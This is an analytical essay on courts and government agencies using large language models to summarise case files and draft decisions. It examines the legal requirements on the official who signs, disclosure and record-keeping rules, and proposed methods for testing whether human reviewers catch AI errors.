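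Arbel and Hoffman's case is probably strongest for contracts. Two companies can agree in advance to use a named model to settle the meaning of an unclear term, much as they can choose an arbitrator, and they can fix the prompt before anyone knows whom the answer will favour. A person claiming a disability benefit has made no such agreement. The comparison with more expensive methods also matters more in a small dispute, where the realistic alternative to an LLM may be the judge's hunch.

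The law professors Frank Pasquale and Gianclaudio Malgieri would set the limit by outcome and exclude AI output from the justification of adverse decisions. An agency could then use AI to approve obvious claims quickly, but an official would have to find her own reasons for refusing a claim. The rule is appealing for benefits and asylum because a wrong refusal usually harms the applicant more than a wrong grant harms the public. It is hard to apply in a lawsuit between two people, since every judgment is adverse to one of them. It could also fail in an agency, because once AI has sorted out the obvious grants, an official may open every remaining file expecting to refuse it.

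Supporters of AI reply that critics compare it with an ideal judge. One of the British judges pointed out that people bring 1.5 million small money claims a year and that the vast majority never reach a judge. Saxena reports that Klapper, who sells a product that promises to help, says eight in ten American state court hearings are delayed. Courts also delegated their writing before LLMs existed, as when the judges in Georgia and California signed orders that lawyers had drafted.

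This reply is right that the alternative is often a hurried decision or none at all. But the orders in Georgia and California went wrong because the judges signed text without checking it, and giving them more text to sign would not correct that habit. Overload is a good argument for handing over tasks that somebody can check quickly. Thomas gives an example from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court he sits on. People without lawyers filed 49 per cent of its appeals last year, often handwritten, and the court used AI to turn the handwriting into readable text. A clerk who doubts a word can look at the original page.

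### Does writing the reasons test the decision?

Judges who say that an opinion sometimes "will not write" believe that writing does more than record a finished decision. One of the British judges called the written judgment an element of judgment itself. If they are right, a court that leaves the writing to a machine also gives up part of the work of deciding.

The claim is plausible because writing requires a judge to spell out steps that she can skip in her head. Suppose she intends to refuse the warehouse worker's claim because he changed his story about lifting. To write this down, she has to quote both statements, and she then notices that the first was about lifting boxes at work and the second about lifting his daughter at home, so they do not conflict. If she instead asks an LLM to explain why his account was inconsistent, it may simply write that the account was inconsistent.

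In an invented example, a judge starts with the wrong result in 10 of 100 cases. When she writes the opinions herself, she gets stuck on four of those ten and on five of the 90 she had right. Getting stuck is a useful warning, because she started with the wrong result in four of those nine cases, compared with one in ten overall. If an LLM fluently drafts all 100 opinions, she loses this warning.

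No one knows how often writing changes a judge's mind, because the evidence is mostly what judges remember. American judges have also let clerks write for generations, so many already do without the test of writing out the argument themselves, or rely on a clerk to tell them when it doesn't work. A skilled human writer can defend a bad result too. And a judge who changes her mind while writing may move from the right answer to the wrong one.

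An experiment could settle some of this. One of the British judges imagined a randomised trial that gave AI assistance to half the judges and compared how often each group's decisions were appealed. Another objected that it would take 500 years to collect enough data. Researchers could get an answer sooner by giving judges simulated case files that contain a hidden fact that defeats the most tempting result. Each judge would record a provisional decision. Half would then write their own reasons, and half would revise an LLM's draft supporting the result they chose. If writing tests a decision, more of the judges who wrote their own reasons should discover the hidden fact and change their minds.

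### Who should go first?

A judge who reads a machine's recommendation first is likely to anchor on it. Yet one of the British judges saw an advantage in starting with the machine, because a person searching through documents soon begins to think she knows the answer and looks for support for it. "The AI doesn't know what you think the answer is," this judge said. That advantage is lost if the request reveals the judge's view, as Judge Rodriguez's did in the Texas voting case.

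In Shenzhen, the judge decided first, the LLM drafted reasons for her decision, and she then revised them. This order leaves the choice of outcome to the judge, but the LLM isn't used to check that choice, so it doesn't alert her if the outcome is wrong. Liu and Li argue that the sequence can strengthen a judge's existing belief and any bias behind it. Their experiment with judges gave mixed results, so the concern is well founded but unproven.

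Both sequences treat a decision as a single event that either the judge or the machine starts. *AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025) instead divides the work into ten phases. The judge first reads the briefs and the record and does preliminary research without AI. The model then writes a neutral memo that draws no conclusions. The judge asks it for the strongest argument for the lower court's ruling, then for the best counterargument, and for the facts one side emphasises and the other ignores. The model drafts only after the court has settled its position, from a prompt with a blank for the reasons. At the end, people check every citation and factual statement, and chambers keep a record of the model's mistakes.

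Schlegel wrote the guide for his own appeal court, mainly for challenges to interim rulings with short files, and he warns that ordinary commercial tools may struggle with a long trial record. The guide describes one judge's practice and contains no measurements, but he recommends comparing AI-assisted rulings with traditionally drafted ones each month, which would provide some.

### Notes, opposing arguments and fixed grounds

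Schlegel's sequence contains or suggests three remedies that a court or agency could also adopt separately: recording a provisional view, asking for the best opposing case, and requiring that the grounds be settled before drafting begins.

The official writes her provisional view in a few lines, giving the result she expects, the findings it depends on with their page numbers, and how sure she is. She can then notice if a draft pulls her away from her own reading, and the agency can measure how often this happens. Quebec's chief judges attached an optional self-assessment form to their guidelines, on which a judge can indicate whether she formed her own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. But writing down a view may make an official reluctant to change her mind, and it does not protect against errors that agree with that view.

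Asking the model for the best opposing case deals with those errors. The judge should ask in a new conversation and leave out her own view, since models tend to agree with the user. She should also ask for a list of passages in the file that her result does not explain, because she can check those. A persuasive essay is less useful, since an LLM can argue almost any side well. In court, the losing party's lawyer may already have made the opposing case. An official who decides alone, on a file that her own agency put together, has no such opponent, so she stands to gain more from asking. The risk is that a judge or official gives up a correct decision because the opposing argument is well made.

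Requiring the judge to fix her grounds before the model drafts is stricter than requiring her to fix only the outcome. In Shenzhen the judge supplied the result and the model supplied the reasons. If she also supplies the reasons, she can compare the draft with her list and spot any ground she did not decide on. Software could highlight the sentences that match nothing on the list. The rule fails if the list is too thin. If an official writes only "not credible", the model still has to supply the reasons. One of Schlegel's sample prompts, for expanding the factual basis of a passage that seems too conclusory, carries a similar risk, because the model will look for facts that support the passage. The judge would do better to treat the thin passage as a sign that she should reopen the record.

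The three remedies work best together. In the worker's case, the official reads the claim form and both doctors' reports, then writes down that she expects to refuse the claim because treatment seems to have ended in May. She asks the tool for any evidence in the file against refusal, and it finds the July hospital letter. She reads the letter, changes her view, and lists her grounds with page numbers. The tool then drafts the decision from that list. If the tool misses the letter, a colleague or an appeal judge can at least see from her note which assumption to check.

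An agency with thousands of files cannot follow the full sequence for each one. It could require the sequence where somebody's credibility is in dispute or the official expects to refuse, and let AI draft first where undisputed documents support a grant. Somebody still has to decide which files are undisputed. If officials do this by reading AI summaries, they will see the AI's account of every case before they read the file themselves.

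## What does the law require of the person who signs?

An official who approves an AI-written draft after five minutes, without writing down her own view or asking for the opposing case, has ignored good advice. Whether she has also broken the law depends heavily on the country. American courts expect her to consider the evidence but seldom allow anyone to investigate whether she did. European law deals more directly with whether a person took a real part in the decision.

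### "The one who decides must hear"

The leading American cases began in 1933, when the Secretary of Agriculture fixed the maximum commissions that agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents sued, claiming that he had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence and had only consulted his staff. In 1936 Chief Justice Hughes wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that "the one who decides must hear," and the Court ruled that, if the agents' claim was true, they had not had the "full hearing" that the statute required.

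He meant that the officer who made the findings had to "consider and appraise" the evidence behind them. An examiner could take the evidence in the Secretary's place, and "competent subordinates" could sift and analyse it. The Court objected to one man hearing the case and another deciding it. The Assistant Secretary had heard the oral argument, and if he had also made the findings, the Court would have treated that as ordinary delegation.

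An official who signs after reading only an AI summary divides the work in much the same way. She is responsible for the decision, but only the software, which can't be held responsible, has processed the whole file. Her agency would probably argue that an LLM is just another subordinate sifting evidence. The 1936 opinion leaves room for that argument, but the agency would have to show that the tool sifts evidence competently. No American court seems to have decided the point.

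Nevada's referees are in a better position than the Secretary was, because they hear the witnesses themselves. A referee who checks a draft in five minutes may do it badly, but she has still heard the case. The stockyard cases interpret a federal statute and do not bind a state agency directly, though federal law separately requires states to offer a fair hearing on unemployment claims.

The stockyard dispute returned to the U.S. Supreme Court with sworn testimony about what the Secretary had done. The record contained about 10,000 pages of transcript and more than 1,000 pages of statistics. According to *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Secretary "dipped into it from time to time to get its drift". He read the agents' briefs and the oral argument at home, and met with his staff several times. They had drafted 180 findings, which he signed after changing a few of the rates. He described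 the order as "my own independent reactions to the findings" of his staff.

An official who reads an AI draft carefully, checks parts of the file and then signs could say the same. The Court struck down the order but gave two different reasons. In the main opinion, it assumed that the Secretary had understood the evidence well enough. The fault was that the staff who had argued the government's side also wrote the findings, and the agents saw them only when the order arrived. A month later, when it refused to rehear the case, the Court added that the Secretary had not made the findings "upon his own consideration of the evidence". If the main opinion is the rule, an agency can cure the fault by showing the parties the draft and letting them respond. The later statement, if it is the rule, requires the official to consider the evidence herself even when the parties have seen the draft.

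### Ten minutes a case

Either rule is hard to enforce, because courts rarely let the losing side question the person who decided. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the last of the stockyard rulings, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the agents' lawyers should never have examined the Secretary about how he studied the record. Nobody may question a judge in that way, and the Court gave officials the same protection. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), it allowed an exception for a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, and suggested another where the agency has made no formal findings. An AI draft contains findings, so the second exception will seldom help the losing side.

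The pace of work alone does not prove that an official skipped the file. In *Albathani v. INS* (2003), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit reviewed the case of a man from Lebanon whose asylum claim an immigration judge had denied. A single member of the Board of Immigration Appeals had upheld the denial in standard wording that gave no reasons. The court noted that this member was recorded as deciding more than 50 cases on one day in October 2002, or about one every ten minutes, and that "the record of the hearing itself could not be reviewed in ten minutes".

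The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit still refused to infer from the numbers that the member had not done the required review, and added that any lapse would have been harmless in this case. The numbers came from the Los Angeles Times' *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed*, in which the Justice Department disputed them, saying that the date on a decision was the day it was mailed. Board members privately acknowledged, however, that some of them decided as many as 50 cases a day.

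The court said that evidence of systemic violation would have made *Albathani* "a different case". AI tools could produce such evidence as a by-product, because software can log when an official opened a draft, whether she opened the transcript, and when she signed. If one office's logs showed 5,000 approved drafts but only 400 opened transcripts, a court would not need to ask any official what she was thinking. The agency would probably object that reading the logs is another way of probing officials' minds.

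Trial judges get similar protection when they sign text that somebody else wrote. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court criticised judges who copy findings drafted by the winning side's lawyer, but it still treated the copied findings as the judge's own. An appeals court may therefore overturn them only if they are clearly wrong. A judge who adopts an LLM's findings could claim the same treatment. However, the losing side in *Anderson* had seen the proposed findings and answered them at length, whereas parties usually don't see an LLM's draft before the judge signs it.

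### Reasons the agency cannot replace later

American law controls what an agency writes more strictly than how its officials reach their view. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The commission had approved a company's reorganisation on the condition that the company's managers give up the benefit of shares they had bought while the plan was pending. It said it was applying principles courts had already established, but the Supreme Court found that those principles did not forbid the purchases. The commission also defended its order by citing its experience with reorganisations. The Court would judge the order only on the grounds the commission had relied on when issuing it.

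The rule makes skimming a draft risky for the agency. Suppose an official approves a draft that refuses the warehouse worker's benefit because his treatment ended in May, although the July hospital letter shows that it didn't. The agency's lawyers may find other evidence in the file that he could do substantial work, but a federal court will not uphold the refusal on a ground that isn't in the decision. The agency then has to decide the claim again and loses the time it saved by skimming.

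Trial courts face no such rule. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out that an appeals court may affirm a judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons for it. An appeals court could therefore set aside an agency's decision because of a faulty paragraph from an LLM, yet affirm a trial judge's decision that contained the same paragraph.

The rule in *Chenery* concerns the written reasons, though, and LLMs are good at producing those. The First Circuit held in *Albathani* that the reasons need not come from the official who made the final decision, as long as they come from somewhere in the agency. When people wrote all the reasons, a court that found them adequate could be fairly sure that somebody had worked through the case. But an LLM can write reasons that a court would find adequate for a decision that nobody has considered.

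### How much more care does due process require?

American courts use a balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide whether an agency's procedure meets the Constitution's requirements. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing. The Supreme Court weighed what he stood to lose, the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the burden that safeguard would place on the government. It decided that he was not entitled to a hearing before his benefits stopped, partly because the evidence was mostly medical reports and partly because he could have a full hearing later.

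For a referee who approves drafts in five minutes, the extra safeguard might be another 30 minutes with the transcript. Over 1,000 appeals, that adds 500 hours. If the reading corrects 25 wrong refusals, each correction takes 20 hours of staff time, which seems reasonable when weeks of somebody's income are at stake. If a better tool leaves only five wrong refusals to correct, each correction takes 100 hours. The numbers of corrections are invented, and courts do not calculate so exactly, but the constitutional argument for more reading gets weaker as the tool improves.

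Two features of *Mathews* help the worker. Eldridge's case depended more on doctors' reports than on credibility, so the ruling is a weaker precedent for an appeal that depends on whether a worker quit or his manager fired him. The Court also relied on the full hearing that came later. If an LLM drafts the decision after that hearing too, and an official approves it in minutes, the later stage no longer makes up for the limited review at the first.

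The balance depends on error rates, and the person who challenges the procedure usually has to show that the risk of error is serious. Only the agency can measure that risk, so an agency that never tests its reviewers is harder to challenge than one that tests them and publishes a bad result.

### When a recommendation counts as the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A public authority can take such decisions if legislation authorises them and protects the person's rights. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can also give their own view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

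Whether Article 22 applies then depends on the word "solely". Under European data protection regulators' guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, so an agency cannot avoid Article 22 just by having somebody click "approve". Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since adopted a similar test, treating a decision as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Home Office officials who actually read the asylum transcripts easily pass this test, but an official who relied on the summary alone might not.

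In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked for details, SCHUFA disclosed only its general method, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers, such as the bank, made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. On any other reading, the woman would have had no remedy against the bank, which could not explain the score, or against SCHUFA, which would deny having decided anything.

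A drafted decision looks like an even clearer case than a score, because it contains both the outcome and the reasons, and an official who signs it unchanged has drawn on it about as strongly as anybody can. But there are two good arguments on the other side. First, the gap that worried the court hardly exists when one agency both runs the tool and signs the decision, because the worker knows whom to challenge. Second, an official can check a draft's reasons against the file, unlike a bank clerk, who can't see how a score was reached. If she checks the reasons and agrees with them, they become hers even if she changes no words, and nobody needs to know how the model produced them.

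A court that treated drafts like scores would therefore need to look at more than how often officials sign them. Officials who approve 98 drafts in 100 without changes may have read the files and agreed, or may never have opened them. Better evidence would be what the officials read, how much time they had, and whether managers penalised them for disagreeing. The Court of Justice does not seem to have ruled on such a case yet.

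Germany's administrative procedure act allows a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the authority has no discretion or room for judgment. If a court found that officials had merely passed on a machine's drafts in cases that call for discretion, such as many building permits, the decisions could be unlawful even if they were good decisions.

### The AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 regulates the tools as well as the decisions. It imposes the heaviest duties, short of a ban, on systems it classes as high-risk. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (Gültekin-Várkonyi, 2025) explains that these include AI that judicial authorities use to help them establish facts, interpret the law or apply it to a case. Separate entries cover tools for deciding who is eligible for public benefits and tools that help examine asylum, visa and residence applications. None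 of these entries covers an LLM that drafts building permits, though the applicant may have as much at stake as many litigants.

The Act exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves a person's finished work, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption clearly covers software that removes names from judgments or corrects a judge's spelling, but not a tool that drafts findings. Summaries are harder to classify. A vendor can call them preparatory, but the exemption also requires that the system not materially influence the outcome, and a summary that leaves out the police's second visit has a material influence. Gültekin-Várkonyi complains that the Act offers no clear method for identifying its risk categories.

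A court that uses an ordinary chatbot may take on the duties of a manufacturer. The Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, and an organisation that changes a general system's purpose to a high-risk one can become its "provider", with those duties. A court administration that told judges to research cases with a public chatbot would have to consider whether it had become a provider.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard that output and stop the system. Another article of the Act requires organisations that use the system to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support.

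The list is good, but awareness is its weakest item. The students in the flight simulator knew their aid was imperfect and still usually followed its wrong instructions. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification and requires, with some exceptions, that at least two people separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for judgments or asylum decisions.

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, including those in courts and asylum offices. Until then, the main legal requirements come from Article 22 of the GDPR and each country's own administrative law.

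### Rulings that survived and rulings that fell

A few courts have had to decide whether a judge's use of AI invalidates a ruling. In T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court let the Cartagena judge's ruling stand because he had reasoned his way to a decision before using ChatGPT, but it did not approve of everything he did. The court ruled that AI must never replace a judge's own reasoning, and that a judge who uses it must disclose this and verify its output. It also told the body that runs Colombia's judiciary to issue guidelines.

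The ruling suggests a practical test: whether the remaining reasons support the result once the AI-generated text is removed. They did in the Cartagena case. In Quebec, the invented sources the arbitrator cited were central to his reasoning, and the Superior Court set his award aside.

The test only works if somebody can tell which words the AI wrote. In October 2025 an appeals court in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, annulled a criminal conviction because the trial judge had left in his judgment a chatbot's remark that a section was ready to copy and paste. The appeals judges could not establish how much of the reasoning was his, and they ordered a new trial before another judge. If he had deleted the remark, the judgment would have shown no sign that he had used a chatbot. The American cases raise the same difficulty, but the Argentine court treated the doubt as a reason to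 annul, while the First Circuit presumed that the official had done her job.

### Do oversight rules assume an ability people lack?

Most of this law is based on the assumption that a person who tries to oversee a machine can do it. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, disputes that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policies from around the world and found three approaches. Some policies restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials remain free to override the machine, and some require that human involvement be "meaningful".

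Green's first objection is that people can't do what the policies ask. The research he reviews finds that they struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice, and that they both follow it when it is wrong and override it when it is right. Training and explanations have not reliably fixed this. His second objection is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it lets an agency justify adopting a faulty tool by pointing to the oversight. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who signed.

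Time pressure makes the problem worse. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that the people who review bans of Gmail accounts "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to get through. Asylum officials with productivity targets may face the same pressure.

One reply is that Green's evidence comes largely from scores and predictions, which a reviewer can only accept or reject. A draft gives reasons that she can check, so people may oversee drafts better. They may also do worse, since a persuasive argument is harder to resist than a number. No one has run the experiments that would show which is true of officials who review rulings. A stronger reply is that the quality of oversight depends on its design. People caught more of a machine's mistakes when they had to make their own decision first, or when checking was easy.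 This is a reason to demand better oversight instead of giving up on it, but it also supports Green's complaint about rules that only require a human to be present.

Defenders of the rules can also point out that a signature is there to make somebody with legal authority answer for the decision, as well as to catch errors. Green's second objection has some force here too, because it is hardly fair to hold an official responsible for an omission that she had five minutes to find in a five-hour hearing.

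He proposes to move the burden from the official to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and present evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Neither Nevada nor the Home Office would have met the first requirement on the evidence they have published. Nevada's contract set a target for the tool's accuracy but none for the referees who check it. The Home Office's pilot removed the bad summaries before officials saw them, so it could not measure whether officials would have noticed. Either agency could measure how well its staff catch errors by planting known ones and counting how many they find at their normal pace.

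A small tribunal can't run such a study for every software update. And while an agency gathers its proof, people keep waiting for decisions from officials who make serious mistakes without AI, as the Home Office's review of its asylum grants found. Green's demand is easiest to defend when an agency imposes a tool on thousands of cases, because one study can cover them all. Democratic approval also suits agencies better than courts, since a legislature that could veto a judge's research software would gain some influence over how she decides cases. A judicial council could instead require the same evidence, publish it for comment, and make the final choice itself.

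## What should be disclosed, recorded and open to appeal?

An agency can publish evidence about its reviewers only if it has kept a record of what they did. The people whose cases it decides need to know whether software was used. If the warehouse worker knows that software summarised his file, he can look for what the summary missed. If he then appeals, the judge needs a way to tell whether the official ever saw the July hospital letter. A rule can cover what the parties learn, what the institution keeps or what a higher court may examine without covering the other two.

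### What Judge McNall told the parties

When Christopher McNall, a tax judge in the First-tier Tribunal, decided *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* in August 2025, he added eight paragraphs on his use of AI. He had to decide which documents HMRC, the British tax authority, should hand over in eleven appeals about offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake. He told HMRC to search again for tax returns, forms and correspondence, but refused the request for its internal papers.

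He had used Copilot Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that judges reach through their own secure platform, mainly to summarise the documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and did no legal research with the tool. He weighed the arguments and decided the terms of the order himself. He thought the case suitable because it raised a narrow procedural question, both sides had put their whole position in writing, and he did not have to judge anybody's honesty.

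Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* described McNall's ruling as apparently the first published British decision of its kind. The title goes a little further than McNall did. He mentioned only summaries, but left it unclear whether any of their wording ended up in the decision.

McNall made the statement voluntarily. He wrote that judges do not generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, but he thought it appropriate to do so in this case, the first time he had used AI for a decision. The statement was of some practical use to the parties, who had written all the submissions themselves. They could compare his decision with their own arguments, and they had 56 days to ask for permission to appeal. But they never saw Copilot's summaries, so if he had not addressed one of their points, they could not have told whether he had rejected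 it or Copilot had left it out.

### Which rules require disclosure

Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) is much stricter about disclosure in court administration than in judging. Rule 10.430 required every court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy by 15 December 2025. The policy must require a label naming the AI system on any work for the public that consists "entirely" of AI output. The policy covers court staff in all their work, but judges only outside their casework. When judges decide cases, Standard 10.80 recommends only that they "consider whether to disclose" AI use in content for the public.

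A California court must label a press release written entirely by a chatbot, but a judge may issue a ruling based on an AI draft without disclosing it. The binding rule on labeling is also easy to avoid, because it covers only works that consist entirely of AI output, and a work no longer meets that condition once someone rewrites a sentence.

| Rule | Who it covers | What they must disclose | Is disclosure binding? |
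|---|---|---|---|
| California Rule 10.430 | Court staff, and judges outside their casework | Public work that consists entirely of AI output | Yes, in courts that allow generative AI |
| California Standard 10.80 | Judges deciding cases | Nothing, but they should consider it | No |
| Brazil's Resolution 615 | Judges | Nothing, since each judge may choose | No |
| Colombia's judgment T-323 | Judges | Their use of AI | Yes |

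The lawyers' institute IAB (2026) points out that Brazilian courts must clearly inform outside users about the use of AI in the services they receive, but judges need not mention it in their decisions.

People who deal with agencies may have to go to court to find out whether AI was involved. Craggs (2025), in *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims*, describes how a Mr Elsbury noticed that HMRC's letters rejecting claims for research tax credits were suspiciously alike. In December 2023 he filed a freedom of information request asking whether AI had been used. HMRC would neither confirm nor deny it, arguing that an answer could help fraudsters, and the information regulator agreed. The tribunal overruled both because it gave more weight to the public interest in transparency. Craggs reported the ruling some 20 months after the request. The order required HMRC to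 say whether it had used AI and when, but that would not tell a company what the software had got wrong in its own claim.

### Should judges have to tell?

The main practical argument for disclosure is that it helps parties find errors, since a party usually knows her own case better than the judge does. She will look up a suspicious citation anyway, but she is more likely to check a ruling for missing facts if she knows that the judge worked from an AI summary. The argument is strongest for the omissions that reviewers are worst at finding.

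Opponents of disclosure reply that judges don't tell the parties which paragraphs a clerk wrote, though a clerk has at least read the file. Their stronger argument is that deliberation should stay secret. A judge can usefully ask a chatbot for the best case against her own view, and she might stop doing so if both sides could later read the exchange.

She might also fear that a losing party would attack the software instead of the ruling. Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor quoted in UNSW's *AI Insider* (2026), warns that using AI to make decisions could undermine confidence in the whole judicial system, even if the output is good. Her warning is a prediction about decisions made by AI, not about judges who admit to using a summary. Researchers could test the narrower question by giving people the same judgment in three versions: one with no mention of AI, one with a statement like McNall's,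 and one with a news report that the judge had concealed her use of AI. The third version matters because silence protects a court's reputation only while the use of AI remains undiscovered.

An advisory committee to New York's courts rejected a requirement that lawyers disclose AI use in their filings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pro-AI Policies Embraced by Court Advisory Panel* (2026). It preferred to treat a signature as certifying that the filing contains nothing fictitious. This is sensible for invented cases, which do the same damage whoever made them up. A duty to disclose AI use would have achieved little in *Campos v. Munoz*, where nobody established who invented the case *Twigg*. But a signature doesn't warn the other side of an omission, because the person who signs doesn't know about it either.

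A judge can avoid much of the conflict by disclosing the summary and keeping her other exchanges with the tool private. McNall's summaries covered only what the parties had sent him. If he had shown them to both sides before deciding, each could have pointed out any missing argument without learning what he thought. The parties would probably quarrel about emphasis, so a tribunal would have to limit each side to one page and a few days to respond.

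Disclosing the AI summary would help more in an asylum case, because the claimant remembers the interview and could check the summary against that memory. The Home Office already has the summary, though it would have to translate it for many claimants. A standard line on every decision saying that "AI may have assisted" would be easy for an agency to add, but it wouldn't give the claimant anything to check.

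### What a usable record contains

An institution needs to record more detail than it gives the parties. McNall was unusually open, but his statement left out details that a record has to include.

| Item | What McNall disclosed | What a full record would add |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Copilot Chat | The model that it ran on that day |
| Date | He decided the application on 12 August 2025 | The time of each request |
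| Material supplied | "The documents"; he listed five submissions and their enclosures as what he had considered | Which of them he gave to the tool, and in what form |
| Request | A summary | The exact words |
| Output | Nothing | The summaries |
| Reviewer's changes | He satisfied himself that the summaries were accurate | What he corrected or added |

Each item helps explain a different failure. If the July letter is missing from a summary, the list of material shows whether the model left it out or nobody uploaded it. The exact request shows whether the official asked for a neutral summary or for reasons to refuse. The version matters because a fault may affect every file processed with the same model.

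The High Court of Kerala's policy, as quoted by Bar and Bench, already requires courts to keep a detailed audit of every use of AI, including the tool and the "human verification process adopted", and to report errors in the output of approved tools. These duties apply to district judges and everyone who assists them, including interns, but SpicyIP's *Bench and Bot* (2025) notes that the High Court did not apply the policy to itself. Such records seem to be rare elsewhere. Williams cites computing practitioners and state governments that found systems for auditing AI and recording incidents largely absent.

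Busy clerks who have to describe their verification by hand will soon write "checked" on every file. Software can keep a better record by saving the text before and after editing, along with the source pages the reviewer opened. Saving requests and answers automatically is easy, as ChainForge's archive shows. The harder problem is that a full record creates a second copy of medical letters and asylum interviews. A court could avoid making that copy by storing a reference to the exact version of each document in the case file.

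### Who may see the record, and when

Nobody outside chambers should be able to read a judge's exchanges with an AI tool until the judgment is issued. A court president who could read them would learn which way the judge was leaning while there was still time to influence her. The court can instead collect counts that don't reveal what the exchanges said, such as how many drafts the tool produced and how many of them judges changed substantially.

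Agency managers already have access to their officials' files, so confidentiality is less of an obstacle in agencies. The danger is that managers will use the record as a performance target. If they reward officials who change few drafts, officials will stop correcting them, and if they reward changes, officials will make trivial ones, such as replacing "however" with "but".

The claimant needs the summary and a notice of how the official used it no later than the refusal letter, because the time limit for an appeal starts then. The agency should keep the full record at least until every appeal is over. Deleting it after McNall's 56 days would be too early, since an appeal may take much longer.

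A higher court normally works from the decision and the case file. McNall cited the Upper Tribunal's test in *Medpro*. Under that test, a fair reading of the decision must make clear that the judge has brought "independent judgment to bear". A court can apply this test without any record of AI use, but an LLM can write paragraphs that pass it. Courts, especially in the United States, are also reluctant to question decision-makers about how they reached a view.

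Limited access would respect that reluctance. The worker would first have to identify a specific fault in the decision, such as not mentioning the July letter. The appeal court would then privately examine only the part of the record that concerned the letter. If the summary had left out the letter and the official had never opened it, the court would know that she hadn't considered it, without having to question her. If she had opened it, the court would still presume that she had done her job. These limits would prevent losing parties from searching every exchange for something embarrassing.

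### Finding out whether review works

A record of what reviewers changed does not show what they missed. For decades, researchers have measured how often people in cockpits, control rooms and clinics accept correct output from automated systems and catch incorrect output. Williams reports that studies of legal AI count the tools' failures but do not measure how likely anyone is to catch them.

An agency can directly measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting some in drafts. It could take 60 closed cases, put one known error into each draft, and mix them with sound drafts in the ordinary queue. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers catch 19 of 20 citations of invented cases, ten of 20 misdescribed rulings and four of 20 omitted facts. The overall catch rate would be 55 per cent, even though reviewers missed four out of five omissions. With only 20 omissions, the true catch rate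 for them could be anywhere from about 8 to 42 per cent, so the agency would have to repeat the exercise. It should never plant errors in live cases, because somebody could lose their income if a reviewer missed one.

Deciding a sample of cases a second time can reveal errors that nobody thought to plant. An official who has not seen the draft or the first result decides each case again from the full file, without the tool. Two officials will sometimes disagree even when neither uses AI, so the agency also needs pairs of decisions made without the tool for comparison. If the pairs disagree in 18 per cent of cases when one official used the tool and 12 per cent when neither did, the tool may be changing outcomes. With 100 cases in each group, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance, but with 1,000 in each it probably would not be. A benefits agency decides enough cases to run this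 test, but a small tribunal does not. If the second official finds a wrong refusal, the agency has to reopen the case, which may be one reason managers are reluctant to run the test.

Counting edits takes less work than the other methods, but a single month's count is hard to interpret. Comparing counts over time is more informative. If officials changed the findings in 12 per cent of drafts in January and 5 per cent in June, while the tool and the mix of cases stayed the same, the drafts probably did not improve, and the officials may have stopped checking them.

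Some institutions have tried parts of this. The Home Office's specialists checked a sample of live summaries, and Nevada ran its tool on old appeals, but both tested the software, not the people who review its output. The researchers who inserted errors into legal briefs also tested software, though a court could give the same briefs to its clerks. Judge Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, a safeguard that would also serve as a test if chambers counted the errors the second clerk found. Judge Schlegel's guide recommends a monthly comparison of AI-assisted and traditional rulings.

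### Correction, appeal and discipline

The quickest remedy is for the judge or agency to correct the decision. An appeal can do the same, but only for the person who brings it. Suppose the Home Office discovers that one version of its tool tended to leave out events mentioned late in the interview. If it had recorded which version it used in each case, it could find everyone it had refused with that version's help, whether or not they appealed, and look at their transcripts again.

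Discipline targets the judge rather than the ruling. Kerala's policy allows it, and State Senator Michelle Hinchey proposed it for New York in bill S.10741 on 16 November 2026. Post Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) reports that a judge would commit misconduct by knowingly or recklessly including, relying on or adopting fabricated legal authority in a ruling. Despite the article's title, the bill would not ban AI, and using it would not in itself be misconduct. Good-faith interpretations and immaterial errors would be exempt.

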